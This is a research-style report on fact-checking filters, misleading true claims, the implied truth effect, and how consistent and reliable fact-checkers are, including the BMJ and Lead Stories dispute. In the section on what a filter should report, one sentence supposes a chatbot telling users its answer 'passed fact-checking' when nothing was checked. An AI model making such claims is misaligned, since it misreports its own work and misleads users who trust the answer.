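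A filter might do something similar by having a language model write out what a post implies and then searching the database for that implication. The Tribune headline would become "The vaccine killed a healthy doctor", which might match an existing fact-check. Yi's results suggest that models can write out what a post implies. Five models received each message with a short description of its background, but no fact-check. Between 84% and 97% of their descriptions of what a reader would conclude matched the reference answer in meaning.

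However, those reference answers came from annotators working with an AI model, and Yi did not ask ordinary readers what they had concluded. The models were also much worse at identifying how a message misled, or whether it misled at all. The best macro F1 for identifying the method was 0.52. For recognising messages that were not misleading, the best F1 was 0.39, and four models scored below 0.2. These last scores are uncertain because only 63 of the 2,216 messages were not misleading, but they suggest that such a filter would often flag innocent posts, which causes the same trouble as false matches.

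The ordinary mainstream articles in Goel and colleagues' comparison group contained an average of 0.58 narratives from the misinformation list. A filter that flagged every match would catch a lot of normal reporting, including articles that explain why vaccinated people should wear masks by saying that they can spread the virus.

### "Missing context" verdicts

Fact-checkers have a verdict for content that misleads without stating a checkable falsehood. Facebook added a "missing context" rating in August 2020. Poynter (2020) reported the company's example of a video in which an official says "I would support this initiative if …", cut so that the official seems to support it unconditionally. Rappler reported another example, a post saying that a programme's funding had been "zeroed out" when it had only been reduced. That post is false, which shows how hard it is to define the category clearly.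 Meta's description of the rating now also includes content that implies a false claim without directly stating it.

Such a verdict applies to one framing. A fact-checker could explain that nobody knew why the doctor in the Tribune headline had died, but that verdict would not cover the next death reported in another newspaper. Meta extends notices only to near-identical copies, so each new headline would need its own review, unlike a recurring hoax. While the CDC was still investigating, a fact-checker could say that the cause was unknown but could not rule out the vaccine.

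The fact-checker also has to judge what readers will infer, and readers differ. A doctor who sees the Tribune headline may think of coincidence, while a nervous patient may cancel an appointment. X's Community Notes system leaves that judgement to its users. According to *Request a Note* (2025), the system's form lists "a misrepresentation or missing important context" separately from a factual error. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) tested whether AI could reuse these notes on another network, Bluesky. The models were instructed that a note could apply even to a true post if it would keep "a reasonable reader" from being misled, and they had to judge what such a reader would think.

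Fact-checkers in Meta's programme can't rate some misleading content. Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* excludes politicians' speech, and also opinions unless they rest on false information. In Yi's collection, 43.9% of the messages came from politicians or candidates. Outside Meta's programme, "missing context" verdicts are hard to pick out because publishers use their own wording. Yi counted 24,869 different rating labels in about 261,000 records.

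### The free-speech objection

Many people who accept that a platform may act against false statements would object if it acted against true ones because of what they might suggest. The Tribune story reported a real death that a public agency was investigating. Doctors first notice real side effects through reports of individual cases, so a filter that suppressed such reports during a vaccination campaign might hide a danger. Whoever decides what a true statement implies also has great power over what people can say, since almost any inconvenient fact could support a false conclusion.

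Allen, Watts and Rand take this objection seriously, calling the choice between free expression and preventing harm "an extremely challenging normative question with no straightforward solution" in a passage that Penn Engineering quotes.

The usual reply is that adding context to a post does not remove it. When Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta's fact-checking programme had become a "tool to censor" users, the International Fact-Checking Network answered that "the freedom to say why something is not true is also free speech", as Context's *Meta drops fact checkers in US* reported. It also pointed out that Meta, not the fact-checkers, decided what to do with flagged posts. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) similarly describes Community Notes as speech that answers other speech. In one case, a note on a post about vaccines explained that the study behind the linked article covered only the years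 up to 2019, before COVID-19 vaccines existed. Readers could still see the post and the article, and judge the note for themselves.

This is a good answer for an accurate note or label, but a weaker one when the verdict has other consequences. Meta, for example, leaves "Missing Context" posts in feeds but won't recommend them or accept them as advertisements. Even a note alone can affect how many people see a post. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) found that people engaged less with misleading posts after notes appeared on them. This effect is much milder than deletion and comes largely from readers changing their minds about sharing, but the author of a true post may still feel punished.

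Bayiz, Amini and Topcu (2026), in *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection*, propose moving less credible posts down the feed instead of filtering them out, which they argue avoids censorship. But few people scroll to the bottom of a feed, so ranking a post low enough has nearly the same effect as removing it. The post's author may also never find out, whereas a visible note on the post would at least let them reply.

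Publishers can avoid some of these conflicts by writing better headlines. According to MIT Sloan, Rand advises them to ask whether a headline is likely to mislead people, as well as whether it is false. When they don't, a short note can often add the missing context. Allen says that the most popular story on Facebook before the 2020 US election was about military ballots found in the trash, most of them for Trump. The story was true, and voters had good reason to want to know about it, but the headline did not mention that there were nine ballots, seven of them for Trump.

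## What do people conclude when a claim carries no label?

When a platform puts warnings on some false posts, readers may assume that somebody has checked the rest. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) named this side effect. It matters for database filters because the false posts these filters miss reach readers without a label.

MIT News quotes David Rand, one of the researchers, calling the inference "actually perfectly rational", since a reader can't tell whether an unlabelled story has passed a check or is still waiting for one. But how much a missing label should reassure readers depends on the share of stories that fact-checkers check.

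### A missing label as evidence

Suppose a reader gives a claim a probability *p* of being true before looking for a label. Fact-checkers label a share *c* of false claims and never label a true one by mistake. By Bayes' rule:

P(true | no label) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

The denominator counts all claims without a label, which are the true claims and the false ones that went unlabelled. The table starts with 1,000 true and 1,000 false claims, so *p* is 0.5. The 22.8% comes from the invented example in the first section, and the 4.8% comes from the same example with most fact-checks arriving late.

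| Share of false claims labelled | False claims without a label | Chance that an unlabelled claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 4.8% | 952 | 51.2% |
| 22.8% | 772 | 56.4% |
| 75% | 250 | 80% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

When coverage is low, a missing label is almost no evidence that a claim is true. A reader who knows this is no worse off with the labels. At 22.8% coverage, this reader gives the labelled false claims no credence and the other 772 of the 1,000 a 56.4% chance each of being true, so average belief in the false claims falls from 50% to about 44%. But a reader who thinks fact-checkers catch 75% of false claims gives those 772 an 80% chance each, and average belief rises to about 62%. For readers who reason this way and trust the labels, partial labelling increases average belief in false claims only if they overestimate coverage.

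Pennycook and colleagues developed a fuller model that also allows for fact-checkers' mistakes. In that model, a warning lowers belief in a claim and a missing warning raises it, whatever the reader believed beforehand.

### The experiments on implied truth

For their first experiment, Pennycook and colleagues recruited 5,271 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in July and August 2017. Each person rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. A control group saw no labels, while everyone else saw six of the false headlines labeled "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers", the wording Facebook then used.

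On a scale from 0 to 1, the control group rated false headlines 0.220 on average. A label lowered this to 0.187. In the group that saw labels on some headlines, the average for unlabelled false headlines rose to 0.229, and unlabelled true headlines rose from 0.530 to 0.542. These changes are small, and the implied truth effect was about a third the size of the warning's own effect. When the researchers asked some participants what a missing label meant, 21.5% said it meant that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

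The second experiment, in February 2019, used a red "FALSE" stamp that was much harder to overlook. All 1,568 participants used social media and were willing to share political content there. Each saw 16 true and 16 false headlines and said which they would consider sharing. One group saw "FALSE" on three-quarters of the false headlines, and another also saw "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true ones.

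| Would consider sharing | No labels | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines with a label | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False headlines without a label | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True headlines with a label | – | – | 46.0% |
| True headlines without a label | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

Adding "TRUE" labels removed the effect, as the model predicts, because participants could then infer that an unlabelled headline had not been checked. The share who thought that unlabelled headlines had been verified fell from 38.3% to 16.0%. But participants also became less willing to share true headlines that had no label, which would be a problem on a platform where most accurate posts never get one.

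Participants in the "FALSE"-only group had good reason to trust the unlabelled headlines. The instructions said that Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines, and 16 of the 20 unlabelled ones were true. The experiment shows that people respond to high coverage roughly in line with Bayes' rule, but not how they respond on a platform that labels only a few per cent of false posts, where the same confidence would be a mistake.

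Pennycook and colleagues warn that if fewer than about a third of false headlines carry a label, labelling could increase belief in false news overall. In their sharing results, a label reduced willingness to share by 13.7 points and a missing label increased it by 6.4, so the two effects balance when 32% of false headlines have labels. Based on accuracy ratings, the break-even point is lower, at 21%. Both calculations assume that the implied truth effect stays the same size as coverage falls, but they acknowledge that it may shrink if people think most headlines go unchecked.

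An independent test found no such effect. Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021), in *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, surveyed 2,994 people on Mechanical Turk in May 2017. Participants saw six false and three true headlines, with "Disputed" tags, "Rated false" tags or none. Both tags lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, and "Rated false" lowered it more, but neither measurably changed belief in untagged headlines. With only about 400 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.01 that Pennycook and colleagues found, and Clayton and colleagues rule out only large effects on untagged headlines.

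Researchers found that a general warning about misleading articles, which didn't single out any headline, made people believe true headlines less. A platform that tells users to be suspicious of everything, so that they don't assume unlabeled claims are true, may therefore reduce their trust in accurate news.

### Whether labels are still worth having

Evidence that labels work on the posts that carry them is much stronger than evidence for their side effect on unlabeled posts. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. On average, labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Among the people who trusted fact-checkers least, the reductions were 12.9% and 16.7%.

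These are relative reductions, and they vary with the design of the label. In Pennycook and colleagues' experiments, the small "Disputed" tag cut accuracy ratings by 15%, while the red stamp cut willingness to share by 46%. The two experiments measured different outcomes, so the difference can't all be attributed to the stamp. In an earlier review, *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023), Martel and Rand also concluded that the benefit depends on how platforms implement labels and on what they label.

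Platforms' own figures are consistent with this. *Fact-checking works* (2024), by Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation with an obvious interest in the answer, cites Meta's report that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a labelled post decided against it. Some would presumably have changed their minds anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how many.

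These findings don't settle how labels affect a whole platform, because the 21 experiments labeled a high proportion of the false posts and real filters label a low one. Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* reported that researchers mostly agree that a label reduces belief in the post it marks, but disagree about the effect on misinformation overall. The sensible conclusion is to keep the labels and try to change what people infer when a post has none.

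### True claims that people doubt

Fact-checkers issue very few "true" verdicts, which limits the obvious remedy of adding "TRUE" labels. Wack and Warren calculated that 8% of verdicts in a dataset of 39 accredited English-language organisations were "true". Among organisations with at least 500 checks, the median share was 1.1%. The exception was Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions with a yes or a no and rated 73.7% of claims true.

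Readers ask about a different mix of claims than fact-checkers choose. As described earlier, Grok judged about half of the questioned posts on X accurate. That is an AI's judgement, but it doesn't seem to reflect a bias towards calling posts accurate. A second AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of a sample of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones, excluding posts Perplexity couldn't resolve.

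Community Notes can't publicly confirm any of these posts. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes saying that a questioned post was not misleading. Other users rated these notes "Helpful" more often than notes that criticised a post (60.6% of ratings against 50.0%). But X's code prevents any "not misleading" note from being displayed, however good its ratings. X says it plans to change this.

In Wack and Warren's data, users who saw no note on a post also had little reason to feel reassured. X displayed a critical note on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Grok judged 51.4% of all posts with a clear verdict to be true, and the share was about 52.8% among those without a displayed note, only 1.4 percentage points higher. Even that difference overstates the evidence available when the user asked, because only 5.7% of the displayed notes were up before the first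 question to Grok.

### When an AI checker is unsure

An AI checker can answer every question, but "I don't know" is a risky answer. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some people said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Depending on their group, they saw no fact-check, a fact-check by ChatGPT, a button that revealed ChatGPT's answer, or a fact-check written by people.

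ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It called only three of the 20 true headlines true, called four false and was unsure about the other 13. When unsure, it typically answered that the event was possible but that it had no information about whether the event had happened.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's made no significant difference, and some of its answers did harm:

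- When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by 12.8 points.
- When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points and willingness to share it by 9.8.

The second result rests on only two headlines, so its size is very uncertain. It also conflicts with earlier research, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, in which people treated an uncertain fact-check as a sign that the claim was false. Perhaps participants had seen ChatGPT reject so many headlines that they took "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true. That would be another case of the implied truth effect, with an answer of "unsure" in place of a missing label.

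The comparison with human fact-checks put the AI at a disadvantage. The human fact-checks were always right, began with a plain verdict and commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers also collected the responses to them a year later. Their benefit came almost entirely from true headlines. The share of people who believed those rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false headlines barely changed. This is a good reason for fact-checkers to publish more verdicts of "true", which they rarely do.

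DeVerna and colleagues generated the AI's answers on 25 January 2023 with a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI has since withdrawn. Newer checkers are better. Wack and Warren cite a test in which Grok-3 agreed with professional fact-checkers almost as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But Grok still gave uncertain answers in early 2026, returning a mixed verdict on 20.0% of the questioned posts it answered and declining to judge another 2.1%. Wack and Warren didn't measure whether users believed those answers, so the finding about unsure answers still needs testing with a current model.

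### What a filter should report

A filter that outputs only "flagged" or "not flagged" builds the implied truth effect into software, because "not flagged" covers both claims that fact-checkers support and claims they have never seen. The filter needs more categories so that other programs using its output can treat these claims differently.

| Output | What happened | What other software can do |
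|---|---|---|
| Checked and contradicted | A matching fact-check found the claim false | Apply the platform's action for that verdict |
| Checked and supported | A matching fact-check found this claim true | Show the fact-check as support |
| Checked, verdict mixed | The verdict was, for example, "half true" | Show the fact-check or ask a person to decide |
| No fact-check found | The search worked, but no entry cleared the threshold | Treat the claim as unchecked |
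| Search incomplete | The database was unavailable or doesn't cover the language | Search again, or treat the claim as unchecked |

"Checked and supported" needs an especially strict match, to avoid errors like the "True" verdict on false mask advice in the Florida test.

The fourth row will be by far the most common, and the one other software is most likely to mishandle. An advertising system might approve every unflagged advertisement. A chatbot might tell users that its answer "passed fact-checking" when the database held nothing on the subject. Developers might use unflagged posts as examples of true statements when they train another model. In the first section's example, that would teach the model that 772 false posts were true. When a program needs evidence for a claim and gets "no fact-check found", it should look for evidence elsewhere or say that the claim is unverified.

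In a news feed, a "not checked" notice would appear on nearly every post, and people would soon stop reading it. The notice makes more sense on a tipline or in a chatbot, where somebody has asked about a particular claim. Even there, DeVerna and colleagues' results suggest that a vague reply could make a false claim more believable, so developers should test the wording on users before they release it. From a reply such as "We found no fact-check of this claim, and most false claims have none", readers would at least learn that a missing fact-check is little evidence that a claim is true.

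## How reliable are fact-checkers' verdicts?

Nobody seems to have measured what share of fact-checkers' verdicts are right, because that would mean reinvestigating a large random sample of published fact-checks. Researchers have mostly compared fact-checkers with one another. People who cite these comparisons often fail to distinguish whether fact-checkers choose the same claims, whether they agree on the claims they share, and whether they are right. Two organisations can check entirely different claims without contradicting each other, and even if they agree on every claim they share, both can be wrong.

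### Most checked claims have only one verdict

Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, compared PolitiFact with the Washington Post's Fact Checker column and found that both had checked only one statement in ten. Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues (2025) report in *FACTors* that the comparison covered 1,503 fact-checks from 2013 to 2016, with 77 shared statements. According to Wikipedia's article *Fact checking*, 1,178 of the fact-checks came from PolitiFact and 325 from the Post, so the shared statements made up 24% of the Post's fact-checks but under 7% of PolitiFact's.

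Later studies with more data also found that fact-checkers rarely check the same claims. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match claims that Snopes and PolitiFact had checked between 2016 and August 2022. Only 749 of Snopes's 11,639 claims (6.4%) matched one from PolitiFact. Altuncu and colleagues collected 118,112 English-language fact-checks from 39 accredited organisations and found that more than one organisation had checked 2,977 of the 113,762 distinct claims (2.6%). Their software matched only claims with very similar wording, so the real overlap is probably larger.

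Fact-checkers' coverage overlaps much more when one organisation tries to check everything. In *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023) started with 513 statements from Donald Trump's first presidency that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. The Washington Post, which was trying to log every false or misleading claim by Trump, had 77.4% of those statements in its database of 30,573 entries. Snopes had covered only eight, and FactCheck.org 21, of the statements in a random sample of 100 PolitiFact fact-checks of Trump.

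Because the two organisations choose different claims to check, a filter usually has only one verdict to go on, though this doesn't make either organisation unreliable. Taking a majority vote among fact-checkers, which some automated systems do, can help with only a few per cent of entries, though these are probably among the most widely shared claims.

### Similar results, opposite conclusions

When two fact-checkers examine the same claim, they give it the same rating about two-thirds of the time. *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo, 2023), the newest study included here from outside the United States, covers five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential campaign. The table lists it with the two American comparisons. The Brazilian figures and Lim's come from Altuncu and colleagues' summary.

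| Study | Fact-checkers | Overlapping checks | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and the Washington Post | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lelo | Five Brazilian organisations | 142 | 97 (68%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 521 (70%) |

Lelo concluded that inconsistency between fact-checkers was widespread, while Lee and colleagues concluded that agreement was high. Their raw results are almost the same, but they differed in how they interpreted the third of verdicts that did not match.

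Lee and colleagues read all 228 pairs with different ratings and sorted them by cause:

- In 98 pairs, the organisations' scales differed. Snopes has categories such as "Miscaptioned" and "Scam" that PolitiFact lacks.
- In 59, they focused on different things. Both found that members of Congress had not voted themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "Mostly False" over "False" because lawmakers' office budgets had gone up.
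- In 57, the software had paired different claims, such as "five people died" and "only one person died" in the January 2021 Capitol riot.
- In 13, Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact called it false.
- One pair was a real contradiction. Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had written that "anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took it to include all Americans, so they disagreed about whether Carson had said this of illegal immigrants.

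The count of one contradiction in 749 pairs is reassuring, but it favours the fact-checkers. The 57 mismatched pairs can't be used to measure agreement, and excluding them raises the share of identical ratings to 75%. However, the researchers read only the pairs that disagreed, so the 521 agreements may include mismatches too. The differences in focus are also real disagreements for a filter. Meta cuts the distribution of "False" posts more than "Partly False" ones, so it could treat the pay-rise claim in two ways depending on which organisation checked it first.

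The agreement rate in Lim's results depends heavily on whether close ratings count as agreement. The 49 identical ratings alone give 64%, and counting another 22 that were close raises it to 92%, according to the Wikipedia article. The two organisations agreed fairly well on plain truths and falsehoods and less well in the middle of the scale, around "Half True" and "Mostly False".

An earlier version of Lim's paper used a stricter measure called Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

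κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Fact-checkers mostly publish "false" verdicts, so they would often agree by chance, and a high percentage of agreement is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Suppose two fact-checkers each call 80% of claims false and 20% true. If they assigned verdicts at random in those proportions, they would still agree on 68% of claims (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The earlier version reported a kappa of 0.52. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017), describes this as much lower than social scientists accept between people coding the same material.

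How often fact-checkers agree also depends on which claims they check. Lim and Lelo studied claims by politicians, which can often be read in several ways, and Lelo attributes the Brazilian disagreements to fact-checkers' conflicting methods and interpretations of what candidates said. Snopes checks many viral rumours, which tend to have a clearer meaning. Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues in which fact-checkers agreed that climate change exists but disagreed about the consequences of the national debt.

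Markowitz and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (0.45) between the severity ratings that PolitiFact and the Post gave to the same Trump statements, but most differences were a single step. One of the larger differences was over Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection. The Post gave it four Pinocchios, its worst ordinary rating, while PolitiFact rated it half true because Trump had once received an award for donating land. The two hardly ever disagreed on whether a statement was basically true or false. Of 64 statements that PolitiFact rated true or mostly true, only one appeared in the Post's database of falsehoods, although the search covered only the same wording and could have missed others.

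Published verdicts aren't fully independent, either. When PolitiFact rejected a rumour that the rapper DMX had a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack, it cited a fact-check that Snopes had published three days earlier. Agreement seems to be lower when fact-checkers rate articles that someone else has chosen. The Washington Stand, an advocacy outlet critical of fact-checkers, cites a 2021 study by Allen and colleagues in which three fact-checkers were unanimous on only 49.3% of 207 articles. Three people will be unanimous less often than two, but the figure is still a useful check on the more favourable results.

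### Turning every verdict into "true" or "false"

Small differences between fact-checkers' ratings do the most damage when a developer converts all the ratings into a single true-or-false field. The earlier version of Lim's paper did this in one analysis, as Poynter (2017) explained, by aligning the two organisations' scales and dividing each into true and false below the third step.

| Step | PolitiFact | Washington Post | After conversion |
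|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | Geppetto Checkmark | True |
| 2 | Mostly True | One Pinocchio | True |
| 3 | Half True | Two Pinocchios | True |
| 4 | Mostly False | Three Pinocchios | False |
| 5 | False or Pants on Fire | Four Pinocchios | False |

Suppose PolitiFact rates a claim "Mostly False" and the Post gives it two Pinocchios. The ratings are one step apart, but they become opposites after the conversion. If PolitiFact instead rates the claim "True", the ratings are two steps apart, but they match perfectly after the conversion.

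The paper reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings", and news sites ran headlines saying that fact-checkers couldn't agree on what was true. Poynter found no statement that one organisation had rated at step 1 and the other at step 4 or 5. For at least seven of the 14, the two ratings were adjacent steps on either side of the cut-off. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, also objected to matching the scales so rigidly, since two Pinocchios might correspond to either "Half True" or "Mostly False".

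A filter's database loses information in the same way when its developer has to fit unclear verdicts, such as "half true", into a true-or-false field. In the collection that Guo and colleagues analysed, counting unclear verdicts as false would give about 41,600 claims a verdict that their fact-checkers had avoided. Counting them as true would be worse, because they would then make up 82% of the "true" entries.

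Guo and colleagues added a third group for unclear verdicts, but this still requires some arbitrary choices. They counted "Misleading" as false and "Missing Context" as unclear, although one fact-checker might easily choose the first label and another the second for the same headline.

Altuncu and colleagues sorted fact-checks into six categories, including "misleading" and "unverifiable". They assigned 68 common short verdicts to these categories by hand, which covered 72,309 fact-checks, and trained a language model to classify the other 45,803. The model was right 84.9% of the time in testing. At that rate, it would mislabel about 6,900 fact-checks, minus any errors the researchers caught when they reviewed its 1,564 least confident answers. The true number may be higher, because the researchers tested the model on fact-checks with short, standard verdicts, then used it to interpret the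 rest.

People seem to categorize verdicts fairly consistently when they read them themselves. In the Florida test of Google's search, three members of Yang and colleagues' team sorted sentence-long verdicts into four categories. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 when they judged whether a fact-check was relevant.

Rothermel and colleagues suggest a better approach, which is to replace the single verdict with four separate scores. These rate whether a picture or video is authentic, whether it appears in its proper context, whether the claim is true, and whether the post leaves out important context. Each score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for complete uncertainty. The old flood photograph from an earlier section would score near +1 for authenticity and near −1 for context, so a platform could see that the problem is the caption, not the picture. AI models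 assign the scores, which therefore contain errors of their own.

Some fact-checkers avoid ratings. *Show Me the Work* (2025), an interview study of fact-checkers, notes that Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica write verdicts of a sentence or more, which can specify the parts of a claim that are wrong. One interviewee said that most misinformation claims are neither true nor false. Written verdicts suit readers much better than they suit filters, which have to choose an action. Developers should at least store the original wording beside any category they assign to it, so that someone can redo the conversion later.

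### Does every political claim have a correct verdict?

The trouble with the middle of the scale might come from the claims being checked. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) argue that fact-checkers treat political statements as if the facts behind them needed no interpretation. They object to giving one verdict to a statement that contains several facts, and to rating predictions. In their view, these practices leave no room for real political debate about facts, so a fact-checker may report an error where there is only a disagreement.

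A single rating such as "Mostly False" can hide the fact that some parts of a statement are easier to check than others. Suppose someone says, "Taxes rose because of the mayor's spending, and they'll rise again next year." Anyone can look up whether taxes rose, but economists might disagree about the cause, and nobody can check next year's taxes yet.

Amazeen (2015) replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* that Uscinski and Butler's critique rested on flawed premises and a poor sample. She said they had drawn examples from outlets that did not fact-check regularly or consistently, and so had repeated the selection problem they complained of. She also presented a study showing that fact-checkers were highly consistent, and argued that they have an important role as long as politicians keep practising unambiguous deception. Her work on television advertisements from the 2008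 and 2012 US campaigns found much more agreement between fact-checkers than Lim did. But Poynter reported that it treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same, which removes most of the disagreements in the middle of the scale.

In his rejoinder to Amazeen, *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) argued that agreement among fact-checkers doesn't establish their accuracy, because fact-checkers with the same political leanings would also agree with one another. He added that Amazeen ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about causes or the future.

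Uscinski's logic is sound, and it limits what any of the agreement studies can prove. But the objection is much stronger for predictions and claims about causes than for forged quotations or false reports of someone's death, where shared political bias is unlikely to explain why fact-checkers agree. Much of what filters handle best, such as recurring hoaxes and copied images, is of the second kind.

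A single verdict on a statement with several parts can cause a filter to mislabel a claim, even when the fact-checker's article is careful. For example, a filter that extracts the true claim "taxes rose" from a post might match it to the database entry for a longer statement about a mayor and label it "Mostly False".

Markowitz and three colleagues ran a small, direct test of accuracy. Each separately investigated ten statements that both PolitiFact and the Post had checked, without consulting any published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight. On the other two, three reached the same answer and the fourth suspected that the statement was false but found the evidence too ambiguous to say so. The researchers say this validated the published results, but ten statements by one president is a very small sample, and they knew that both organisations had already found fault with those statements.

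### Testing the charge of partisan bias

Critics who call fact-checkers biased may mean that they check one side's claims more often or that they judge one side more harshly. Either bias can exist without the other. Suppose two parties each spread 100 false claims, and fact-checkers examine 40 from one party and 20 from the other. Even if all 60 verdicts were correct, a filter that relied on them would flag twice as many false claims from the first party as from the second.

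Counting verdicts by party can't show whether fact-checkers examine one party more closely or judge it more strictly. The Washington Post published 78 fact-checks of false or misleading claims from Joe Biden's first 100 days as president, far fewer than for Trump's, although the same team used the same procedure. Trump may have said more false things, but the figures can't rule out that the team looked harder at him or applied a stricter standard. Even two honest organisations can rate very different shares of the same person's claims false, because they differ in how many accurate claims they check. Lee and colleagues found that 28.7% of Snopes's verdicts were true or mostly true, compared with 11.0% of PolitiFact's.

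Markowitz and colleagues looked for signs of bias by comparing how often the Post had skipped statements by Trump and Biden that PolitiFact checked. It had skipped 22.6% of the Trump statements and five of the 11 from Biden's first 100 days. The researchers acknowledge that 11 statements are too few to support a conclusion. Comparing two mainstream American newsrooms also couldn't expose a bias that both shared.

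Altuncu and colleagues ran a language model trained to detect political slant over the text of the fact-checks. It placed more of the 39 organisations left of centre than right, but still put a significant number on the right. They call the scores indecisive. A model like this responds to an article's subject and wording, including any claims it quotes, so its scores are very weak evidence of whether the verdict is fair.

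To detect selection bias, researchers would need a list of statements that fact-checkers did not choose, such as every factual statement in a debate. People of different political views could rate each statement for importance and doubtfulness without knowing who said it. If fact-checkers still picked one party's statements more often among those with similar ratings, that would be good evidence of bias. To detect verdict bias, researchers would need to give fact-checkers the same statement and evidence, but tell half of them that it came from a Democrat and half that it came from a Republican. A consistent difference between the two groups' ratings could then only be due to the party label. None of the studies described here used either method, so confident claims in either direction go beyond the evidence.

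### The BMJ and Lead Stories

In 2021 a fact-checker put a label on an investigation by The BMJ, a leading medical journal. The journal had published the article, "Researcher blows the whistle on data integrity issues in Pfizer's vaccine trial", on 2 November. The researcher, Brook Jackson, had worked for two weeks at Ventavia, a contractor that ran some of the trial's sites in Texas. Jackson told the journal that Ventavia had falsified data, revealed which patients were getting the real vaccine, used poorly trained vaccinators and been slow to follow up side effects. The BMJ had dozens of internal documents and sent the article to outside reviewers before publication.

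Eight days later, Lead Stories, an American fact-checking company that Meta pays, published *British Medical Journal Did Not Reveal Disqualifying And Ignored Reports Of Flaws* (2021). It reported that Pfizer and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had known about the allegations since 2020 and stood by the trial. Lead Stories rated the British Medical Journal's article "Missing Context" in Meta's system.

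*Facebook versus the BMJ* (Coombes and Davies, 2022) sets out the journal's case that Lead Stories had identified no errors in its article. Lead Stories had called the journal a "news blog", stamped "Flaws Reviewed" across a picture of the article, and put "hoax-alert" in the fact-check's web address. It had also noted that Jackson did not express "unreserved support" for COVID vaccines on Twitter, which has no bearing on whether Ventavia falsified data. Some readers said they couldn't share the investigation at all, and Facebook told one group's administrators that a post linking to it was "partly false".

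Lead Stories answered that accurate reporting can still mislead. Miller (2021), in *Lead Stories' Response To BMJ Open Letter*, pointed out that the headline didn't mention that Ventavia ran only three of the trial's 153 sites, and that the article included no response from Pfizer, Ventavia or the FDA. Lead Stories' *Context Matters* (2022) collected posts by people, including politicians in France, Germany and Ireland, who had taken the article to mean that Pfizer itself had committed fraud. It denied that the label was censorship, noting that the article had attracted more than 120,000 likes, shares and comments on Facebook.

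Lead Stories also did some useful reporting. Ventavia told it that Jackson had not worked on the Pfizer trial, but Lead Stories published an email welcoming Jackson to the trial team.

The label would have been fair with a short note that the article concerned three of the trial's 153 sites. But the fact-check went further and rejected a claim the BMJ had never made, that the article revealed flaws that disqualified the trial's results. Some readers had made that claim, and their posts would have been a better target. Outside review of the article doesn't settle the dispute in the journal's favour, though, because reviewers can approve every statement in an article whose headline still misleads many people.

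Part of the harm came from the way Facebook presented the rating. Lead Stories believed it had chosen the mildest option, "Missing Context", which at the time carried only a label. But users saw a warning that people who repeatedly shared "false information" might have their posts moved down in the feed. Alan Duke, the editor of Lead Stories, agreed that such messages could sound "overly aggressive and scary" but said that only Facebook could change them. A filter that treated "Missing Context" as "false" would make the same mistake with every entry in its database that had that rating.

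### Corrections and appeals

The BMJ struggled to find anyone who would reconsider the decision. Lead Stories declined its request to remove the fact-check. Poynter, which runs the IFCN, referred the journal back to Facebook. Meta said that it played no part in ratings and that publishers must appeal to the fact-checker within a week of hearing about a rating, which left Lead Stories as the only organisation that could reverse its decision.

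Under the procedure Lead Stories described in 2022, a publisher who wants a rating changed sends an email either reporting a correction or arguing that the rating was wrong. The publisher must leave the post online at the same address, because Lead Stories can't change the rating otherwise. This works well when the publisher admits a mistake, but much less well when the two sides disagree, since no outsider hears the case.

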